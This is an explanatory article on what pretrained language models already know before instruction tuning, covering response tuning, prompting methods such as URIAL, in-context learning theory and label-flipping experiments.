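# What pretrained language models must already know before instructions can shape their behaviour

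## What do pretraining and fine-tuning each do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn such networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude in stages. They first *pretrain* the network only to predict text, using trillions of words of web pages, papers and computer code, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It includes *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and usually some reinforcement learning.

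The stages after pretraining use much less data, so they must rely on what the model learned in pretraining. A developer who trains a model to "be honest" with a few thousand examples is relying on pretraining to have taught it most of what honesty involves. If it hasn't, the examples may teach something else.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives a string of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the probability

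$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Pretraining runs real text through the network and adjusts the parameters to lower the average of $-\log p_\theta$ for the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The objective includes nothing about users or helpfulness, but it favours a model that knows a great deal, because the word that follows "the capital of France is" depends on geography, and the next line of a half-finished proof depends on mathematics.

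To write text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the string and repeats. If the string so far is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a recipe could come next, but so could another request, since sentences like this one also appear in lists of similar sentences. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives "Give me a recipe for cake" as an example of a continuation that a model has to unlearn, even though it is a reasonable prediction.

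A base model can also give the right answer and then follow it with unrelated text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the same name, added the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact available, and the visible difference was in the form of the answer and where it ended.

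### Training on answers

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Write $q_i$ for the $i$-th instruction and $a_i$ for its response. With $k$ such pairs, the loss that Hewitt and colleagues minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k} \Big( \log p_\theta(a_1 \mid q_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(a_k \mid q_k) \Big).$$

Instruction tuning uses the pretraining loss but leaves out the instruction's tokens. The model still conditions on those tokens, but it is trained only to write answers, not users' questions. Developers also put every instruction-answer pair into a fixed format, with special marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. After training, those markers act as a cue to answer. The updates are also smaller than in pretraining. Lambert notes that OLMo 2, an open model from 2024, had a peak learning rate (the size of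 each adjustment) of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers to copy. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each a number, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the scorer is an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running tests on a computer program.

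*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The method scores a group of answers to the same prompt, then subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose the model samples eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so training pushes the model toward each correct answer with a weight of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is why *coverage*, meaning how much probability a model already gives to good responses, matters so much here. Instruction tuning doesn't have this limit, because it can train the model on text the model would almost never have produced.

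Lambert traces how these methods developed. Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, people got a single model to do many tasks by *prompting* it with a few worked examples and letting it continue the pattern. In 2021 several projects, of which FLAN and T0 are the best known, rewrote existing language datasets as instructions and fine-tuned models on large mixtures of them. This made performance across tasks much more reliable. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT combined instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on human comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. ChatGPT followed later that year with nearly the same recipe.

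### How much data each stage uses

Recent open models let us compare the stages directly. Ettinger and colleagues list token counts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) does the same for a 3-billion-parameter model. Both models also went through *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that continues text prediction on selected documents.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
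|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 11.2 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | about 140 billion (35 billion, four passes) |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Fine-tuning | 45.4 billion (Think), 3.4 billion (Instruct) | about 8 billion (1.8 billion, four passes) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts (Think) | none |

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as fine-tuning for Think, and about 1,400 times as many for SmolLM3. Instruct has a smaller fine-tuning set of 3.4 billion tokens, but it starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so it was trained on both sets.

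Token counts make post-training look smaller than it is. A reinforcement learning prompt may be one line long, but the Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens on average for each sampled answer, and generating those tokens takes compute. The larger 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 47 days of pretraining and midtraining, then about 9 days of post-training. The team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of chips. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, Lambert puts post-training at about 5% of the total compute, and he expects such shares to keep growing.

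The stages have also become harder to separate. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, and Hugging Face added instruction data in the last part of pretraining. In Olmo 3 7B, the 100 billion tokens of midtraining raised the average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8 and the code score from 19.8 to 31.9, before any fine-tuning. A recent base model may therefore follow instructions easily because it has already been trained on examples of them. Hewitt and colleagues guarded against this by including an early OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining.

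### Four things a model might already know

Saying that a model "already knows" something can mean several things. To respond well to "Give me a vegan recipe for tiramisu for twelve people", a model needs *facts*, such as what goes into a tiramisu, and *skills*, such as scaling up a recipe for four. It also needs some link between *requests and suitable answers*, so that it writes a recipe rather than another request, and a grasp of *the ideas that the words refer to*, such as what "vegan" rules out. These categories overlap somewhat (knowing what "vegan" means involves knowing some facts about eggs), but a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

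A model's skills can improve over its predecessor's while its factual knowledge declines. Ettinger and colleagues built a test called Basic Skills from small tasks such as arithmetic, string manipulation and simple coding. Each task includes all the information needed, and a model can complete it by continuing the text, so the test requires neither outside knowledge nor instruction following. The base model of Olmo 3 7B scores 89.5 on it, against 82.2 for its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B. On trivia questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, the newer model scores 60.4, against 70.8 for the older one. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to the newer model's heavier use of science, maths and code in training. An experiment that shows where a model's facts come from therefore does not settle where its skills come from. This matters when assessing the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim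 that almost all knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects how to respond.

Hewitt and colleagues directly tested whether a model can link requests to answers. They gave it an instruction and compared the probability it assigned to the proper response with the probability it assigned to a response to some other instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B gave the proper response a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Instruction tuning did not improve the figure, which was 77.4% afterwards. On this evidence, the base model could already match answers to requests, while giving even higher probability to text that was not an answer at all. The test is fairly easy, though, because a response to a random other instruction is usually about a different subject. A model could do well just by matching topics, such as a text about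 mascarpone with a question about tiramisu.

Ideas are harder to isolate. One of Lambert's sample instructions is for a chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate. The instruction doesn't need to define that style, because the pretraining text already includes plenty of pirate talk from stories and films. A model with no pirates in its pretraining data would have to work out from the fine-tuning examples alone what the word was supposed to change. The same goes for words like "harmful" or "fair" in a *specification*, a written statement of how a model should behave.

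Skills raise a further problem, because a model may manage a task only now and then. The usual measure for this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. With ten tries, the chance of at least one correct program is almost 100% for the easiest problem, 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest. With a hundred tries, the chance for the hardest rises to 39%.

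In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With five answers, one of them correct, and $k = 2$, six of the ten possible pairs leave out the correct answer, so pass@2 is $1 - 6/10 = 0.4$. The simpler formula, applied to the observed rate of 0.2, would give 0.36, and Chen and colleagues show that this way of estimating pass@k is biased.

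On average, Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one try per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). Comparing the two rates helps distinguish a model that succeeds once in two hundred tries from one that never succeeds, even though both look hopeless on a single try. If later training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@100 unchanged, it has probably made an existing ability more dependable. Both rates also depend on the sampling settings. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best setting for a hundred tries allowed much more randomness than the best setting for one.

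### Necessary or only helpful

An ingredient of pretraining is *helpful* if later training works better, faster or with less compute because of it. It is *necessary* if later training fails without it. Most experiments compare a model that has the ingredient with one that lacks it, under the same training budget. If the first model does better, that shows only that the ingredient helped. For example, Ettinger and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 Instruct with and without first fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning. That step raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, so it was helpful, but the model still worked without it.

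Chen and colleagues found that Codex models learned faster when they started from GPT-3, which had already learned a lot of English, than when they started from an untrained network. The head start didn't make them better programmers in the end, as the team had expected it would. The team suggested that the code dataset may have been so large that the earlier training stopped mattering.

Codex's "fine-tuning" was large enough to serve as pretraining, so it is not evidence that a model can skip pretraining. Codex learned by predicting the next token on 100 billion tokens of code, more than twice what Olmo 3 Think saw in fine-tuning. Instruction tuning uses the same loss, so with enough of the right data it could in principle teach facts or skills from scratch. A claim that a model "must" already know something therefore means that later training, with a given number and kind of examples, would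 fail without that knowledge.

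## Can a model answer instructions before it is trained to?

Researchers can test for the link between requests and answers more easily than for anything else a model might already know, because they can leave that link out of fine-tuning. They can train a model on good answers without showing it which request each one answers. If the model then answers new requests sensibly, it must have learned to match answers to requests in pretraining.

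### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues ran this test and called the method *response tuning*. They started from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and answers, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. This changed each term of the instruction-tuning loss from $\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_i)$ to $\log p_\theta(a_i \mid \varnothing)$. The tokens marking the user's and assistant's turns stayed in place. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model on this data and another on the full pairs. Both copies then answered new instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two answers and scores are adjusted for answer length.

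The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, averaged over five training runs, while the base model won 2.4%. For the early OLMo model, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. Two equally good models would each win 50%, so including instructions in training helped, but training on responses alone produced most of the improvement over the base model.

The training data might still have contained clues to the instructions. The markers included the words "user" and "assistant", which could have indicated the kind of exchange, so the team replaced them with "A" and "B". The win rate fell only slightly, to 41.8%. Some LIMA answers also begin by restating the question. The team used GPT-4 to find 99 of these and remove the restatement, and response-tuned OLMo still had a win rate of 43.3%.

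The ranking test described earlier suggests why this works. The base Llama-2-7B already ranked the right answer above another instruction's answer about as often as the tuned version did, and OLMo's rate hardly moved either, from 74.5% before tuning to 74.3% after. What the base models lacked was a high probability for answers of any kind. A simplified picture of response tuning is

$$p_{\text{new}}(a \mid q) \propto p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q) \cdot g(a),$$

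where $g(a)$ is large for any text that looks like a good answer and does not depend on the request $q$. Suppose the request is for a tiramisu recipe. The base model gives a probability of $10^{-40}$ to a good recipe, $10^{-45}$ to a good answer about tax law, and $10^{-10}$ to a second request, this time for a cake recipe. (These numbers are invented.) If $g$ makes both answers $10^{35}$ times likelier, the tiramisu recipe ends up 100,000 times likelier than either alternative. Fine-tuning never had to mention tiramisu.

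By the same reasoning, response tuning should struggle with a request for a *vegan* tiramisu. A vegan recipe and one with eggs look equally good as answers, so $g$ can't separate them. The tuned model gets this right only if the base model already ranked the vegan recipe higher.

An and Kim (2025), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning independently. Their models responded to a wide range of instructions about as well as instruction-tuned ones. When An and Kim built a safety policy into the answers alone, the models also recognised and refused unsafe requests. The training data contained no requests, so the models had to infer which ones to refuse. But refusals often mention what was requested, so the answers may have carried some of that information.

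### Training on one task, or on none

Response tuning still shows a model a wide variety of good answers. To remove that variety, Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned models on pairs from a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave them the general AlpacaEval instructions. The table shows how often each model beat the one tuned on LIMA.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
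|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, a model tuned only on poems explained it in prose. Narrow training did leave some traces in the maths-tuned model, which often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, the maths dataset's way of marking a final result. It also used the dataset's notation on questions that closely resembled its training problems. Otherwise, the narrow training had little effect on its answers.

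The chess-tuned models were the exception, replying to almost every instruction with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all the games open in one of a few ways, such as "1. e4". A model can learn to begin with those tokens whatever the input, and after writing them, it naturally continues with more chess moves. Recipes also began in a fixed way, with a hyphen for the first ingredient, but a hyphen can start a list of almost anything.

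The single-task models trained on matched pairs, so they could have learned that an answer should follow a request. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, removed the requests as well. They cut 80,000 web articles at a random point, had GPT-4 Turbo write the rest of each, and fine-tuned base models on those continuations. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Mistral-7B rose from 3.73 to 7.29. Its developer's instruction-tuned version scored 6.84.

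Fine-tuning on the articles' original endings did not help. Mistral-7B's score fell to 3.57, and Llama-2-7B's went from 3.88 to 3.82. So more ordinary text is not enough, and the improvement came from something in how an assistant model writes. GPT-4's continuations contained few instructions. A check found instructional content in only 0.7% of them, and in a smaller run of 1,000 samples, filtering out instructions and conversations changed the score from 6.28 to 6.26. A judge might also favour text that resembles its own, but continuations by Claude 3 Haiku, a model from a different company, gave Mistral-7B a score of 6.87 with 10,000 examples, slightly higher than the 6.75 it got with the same number from GPT-4 Turbo. Xie and colleagues say experts would still need to check whether the models really improved or only picked up their teachers' style.

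### Three rules and no training

If so many kinds of fine-tuning lead to instruction following, the change they make may be a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write it by hand. They gave each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$, which depends on the text so far $x$, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities. Their method is equivalent to

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x) \, e^{r(w, x)}}{Z(x)},$$

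where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of zero leaves a token's standing unchanged, and a score of $-5$ makes it about 150 times less likely relative to the others. Three rules set the scores:

- The token that ends the answer gets a score of $15/250$ for every token written so far. After 50 tokens that makes stopping 20 times likelier, and after 200 tokens about 160,000 times likelier.
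- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. "I" gets $-5$ and "should" gets $-6$, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse requests for no good reason. Pieces of the marker tokens get $-4$. An exclamation mark and several formatting symbols get $+1$.
- Any token that has already appeared gets $-1.5$, which cuts its relative probability to 22%.

Suppose that at the start of an answer the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "The" 0.2, and tokens without a score the other 0.2. Multiplying the probability of "I" by $e^{-5}$ reduces it to 0.004. After dividing by the new total of 0.404, "I" has a probability of 0.01 and "The" has almost 0.5. The answer now opens with "The", and the base model writes the rest from its own knowledge of the subject.

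Llama-2-7B with the three rules won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, about the same as the best single-task version. The rate dropped to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the fifteen fixed scores. The rules contain almost nothing about the request, although in the published code the repetition penalty also covers the instruction's words, which discourages the model from copying the question. The base model therefore had to match its answer to the request.

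People who knew what a good answer looks like chose these rules and adjusted the scores by trial and error on 56 practice instructions. The rules prove that a simple change can be enough, but they don't show that fine-tuning makes the same change inside a model. A model with a 24.4% win rate may also still give many poor answers. The study's three sample answers were all coherent, but the team considered only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good.

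### Few tokens change, and a prompt can change them

A year earlier, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had measured how much post-training changes which tokens a model chooses. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's assistant version of the base model Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

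The tokens that shifted most between the base model and the chat model mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", and they were concentrated near the start of answers. When the base model was given the start of the chat model's answer to a question about dog breeds, it also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for the base model to continue with a fluent answer.

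The measurement makes the base model look better than it is, because at every step the model continues text written by the chat model instead of its own earlier output. The 22.3% is also a substantial share, since a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might pick the same move as a strong one 95% of the time. Knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard. Their three rules were meant to fill this gap in the argument by showing that a simple recipe for the changes exists.

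Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the same changes with a prompt. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three example requests with polished answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 4.63 with the prompt, and its official instruction-tuned version scored 4.44.

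*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models, including the base version of GPT-4. The prompt usually did worse, and much worse on follow-up questions.

| Base model | First question: URIAL / official tuned model | Follow-up: URIAL / official tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
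| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Answers to follow-ups are weak partly because each example in the prompt stops after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its official tuned version.

They also found that the method of choosing each token explains much of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the newer Mistral-7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with the full prompt. A repetition penalty was also one of Hewitt's three rules, so base models may seem unable to answer partly because the way their tokens are chosen lets them get stuck in loops.

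Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt version of response tuning, in which the prompt included example answers without their questions. With three examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 this way and 6.95 with the questions included. With six, it scored 6.98 without the questions and 7.81 with them. When each of the six questions was paired with the wrong answer, the score fell to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1. These results suggest that a model can answer instructions without seeing questions matched to answers, but uses the matching when a prompt includes it.

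### Strict instructions and follow-up questions

The 43% result comes from a comparison with a weak baseline, a model tuned on about a thousand examples. Developers train their official assistants on far more. Most AlpacaEval requests are also open-ended, so a relevant, fluent answer can do well even if it misses a detail. Raschka, a machine learning writer, contrasts two kinds of prompt. One ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", which looks like a lot of text on the web, so a base model may simply continue with "Paris". The other asks for a JSON object (a structured data format) with one field, an exact name for that field and no other text, and the model has to obey all of these constraints.

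Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 300,000 article continuations written by GPT-4o mini. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from real users, this model won 33.3% of comparisons with a GPT-4 baseline, while Meta's official Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 20.6%. The official model did better on IFEval, which uses automatic checks for instructions such as "write in more than 400 words". It followed 76.1% of the instructions, while the model tuned on continuations followed 36.0%.

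Including requests in the training data is not enough to close the gap with Meta's model on strict instructions. The same comparison included a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 300,000 synthetic conversations, in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written both the requests and the answers. This version scored 38.6% on IFEval, hardly better than the model trained only on articles. Meta's model had gone through much larger and more varied post-training.

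*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026) separates the ability to track objects in a story from the ability to answer questions about them. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2. On direct questions about the objects, instruction tuning raised accuracy by as much as 52.4 percentage points. On an indirect test of the same skill, with no question, tuning brought no improvement, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already track the objects. But a gain of 52 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could also already answer requests and needed only a small change in style. They seem to connect requests to answers well enough to choose a topic, but much less reliably when the question is precise.

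Learning from the text of the instructions also helps. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned 525 models with different weights on two parts of the loss, one for predicting the instruction's tokens and one for predicting the answer's. Standard instruction tuning gives the first part a weight of zero, but neither that nor equal weighting worked best. Response tuning goes further and removes the instructions altogether, so it probably loses some performance.

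### Instruction data in pretraining

All of these experiments start from a "base model", and they are weaker evidence if its pretraining included instruction data. Some developers add this data on purpose, as the Qwen team at Alibaba did for many tasks when pretraining Qwen2. It also gets in by accident, when people post their chatbot conversations online and a web crawl collects them.

This is why Hewitt and colleagues used the early OLMo model alongside Llama-2-7B, whose training data Meta has not published. Response tuning worked about equally well on both, which is evidence against the explanation that instruction data was deliberately added to pretraining. But OLMo's developers ruled out only data they had added intentionally, so instruction data picked up in the web crawl could still explain the result.

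Audits of open training data show that unwanted material gets in easily, although most have looked for leaked test questions. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team searched popular open fine-tuning datasets for eight-token sequences that also appeared in common benchmarks, and found test questions in several datasets. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a similar search of pretraining corpora. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on test items that its training data contained word for word. The search missed some leaked questions because the copies on the web had slightly different formatting.

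Chat logs are harder to find than test questions because there is no fixed list of them to search for. A search would have to recognise the form of an exchange, which is much older than chatbots. Forums such as Stack Exchange hold millions of questions with answers, and so do advice columns, exam papers and interviews. If a base model learned to match requests with answers from these, it learned from ordinary text, as Hewitt and colleagues suppose. If it learned from chatbot transcripts, it still learned this in pretraining, but a model pretrained without such transcripts might not have the ability. One way to test which happened is to pretrain a model only on text from before chatbots existed, as the developers of talkie did.

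## Does an instruction teach a task or select one already learned?

A base model can often match an answer to a request, but it isn't obvious whether the request teaches the model a task or only indicates which familiar task comes next. This matters to anyone who writes instructions for a model, because if prompts only select learned tasks, no wording, however clear, will get a model to do a task it didn't learn in training.

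### Prompts as evidence

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 as a model that learns tasks from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that the examples often help GPT-3 locate a task it already learned in pretraining, rather than teach it a new one. A few translated sentences can't teach anyone French, for instance, so GPT-3 must have learned the vocabulary and grammar beforehand.

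They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With ten examples in OpenAI's original format, one version of GPT-3 scored 27.9. With no examples, just the labels "French:" and "English:" and the sentence to translate, it scored 33.3. Adding one example to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, partly because the model could mistake the example for an earlier part of the same story. This was only one task, which GPT-3 must have seen often in pretraining, so examples may still teach something in less familiar tasks.

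Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into a theory. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The same inference works on a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likeliest way to continue "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In a simplified form, the theory is Bayes' rule:

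$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task}) \, P(\text{task}).$$

$P(\text{task})$, the *prior*, is the probability the model assigns to that kind of text before any input. $P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})$ is how likely this prompt is in that kind of text. The result, $P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$, is the *posterior*.

As an invented example, suppose "answer the request" has a prior of 0.05, everything else combined has 0.95, and a chat format is 100 times more likely if an answer comes next than if anything else does. The posterior for answering is then 5/(5 + 0.95), or about 0.84. If the prior is one in a million, the same evidence raises it to only about 0.0001. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise it to about 0.5, and four to about 0.99. If the prior is zero, the posterior stays at zero whatever the prompt contains.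 On this view, response tuning works by raising the prior of answering.

Xie, Liang and colleagues proved that a model's predictions come to fit the right task as examples accumulate, even though a list of unrelated examples looks odd as a document. This holds if each example provides more information about the task than the odd format takes away. They also assumed that the prompt's task is one of those that generated the pretraining data. Their proof therefore explains how selection could work, but it can't show whether models also learn new tasks, because the assumption excludes new tasks.

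Real models may also depart from Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Roughly, this means a learner's predictions shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction as it takes in data drawn from those predictions. The formula is probably best treated as an approximation.

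### Wrong labels and misleading instructions

If a prompt mainly identifies a task, its examples could be wrong and still work. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. A typical prompt had 16 examples, such as sentences labelled positive or negative, followed by a new one to label. Across six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, performance mostly dropped by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

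Random labels are sometimes right, so another test used examples with only wrong labels. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples. Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. In terms of the formula, a film review followed by the word "negative" is good evidence that the task is to judge sentiment, even if the review was glowing.

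The wording of an instruction can also matter surprisingly little. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked the right question ("Are we justified in saying that...?"). Others asked a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. They also gave the models a few worked examples, in the prompt for GPT-3 and through fine-tuning for the smaller models. The models learned just as fast with the irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. Every model did worse with at least one kind of misleading question, but which kind varied between models.

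A model given worked examples may not need the instruction, so tests without examples are better evidence of whether it uses the instruction. Most models, including GPT-3, barely beat guessing in those tests. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading questions as with correct ones. Only T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was clearly sensitive to the kind of prompt, and even it did suspiciously well with the bad ones. If a model is asked about sports news and instead judges whether one sentence follows from another, it isn't following the instruction. It's probably relying on the task that usually goes with two sentences and a yes-or-no question.

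Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied what models learn from instructions during instruction tuning. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. They also trained the model on data in which they cut each task's definition down to a list of allowed answers, or removed it if the task called for free text. This model did almost as well as the one trained on full definitions. Training with wrong examples also made little difference when each task had 50 or fewer training items.

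On classification tasks, the untuned model gave the exact answer 12.8% of the time, and only 27% of its outputs were allowed answers. Training on a single item per task raised those figures to 43% and 97%. Picking an allowed answer at random would score 42.6%, so the early gain could have come entirely from learning the format and guessing. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, so it had learned something beyond the format.

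Models trained on more varied instructions rely more on how an instruction is worded. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. When they removed the definitions of free-text tasks at test time, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

### Learning a new rule from examples

Random labels follow no rule, so they can't show whether a model would learn one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed every label, so that good reviews became "negative" and bad ones "positive". They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the reversal would keep its high score, and one that fully adopted it would drop close to zero. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly adopted the new rule. The original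 GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing.

The team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that models could only work out what each label meant from the examples. Performance fell much more for small models than for large ones. On one dataset, Google's PaLM stayed near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance with 540 billion.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain the conflict with the random-label results by separating two abilities. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, without using how they are paired. *Task learning* means learning the pairing from the prompt. On 16 datasets, they measured recognition by using random labels and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers. Recognition appeared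 even in models with 350 million parameters and hardly improved with larger models or more examples. Learning was weak in small models but improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with real labels. Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they mainly observed recognition.

The two abilities can also compete. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pretraining and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning.

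Small models struggle when a new rule contradicts the meaning of a word. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave reversed labels to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All eight scored exactly zero on his measure of how often they answered correctly under the reversed meanings.

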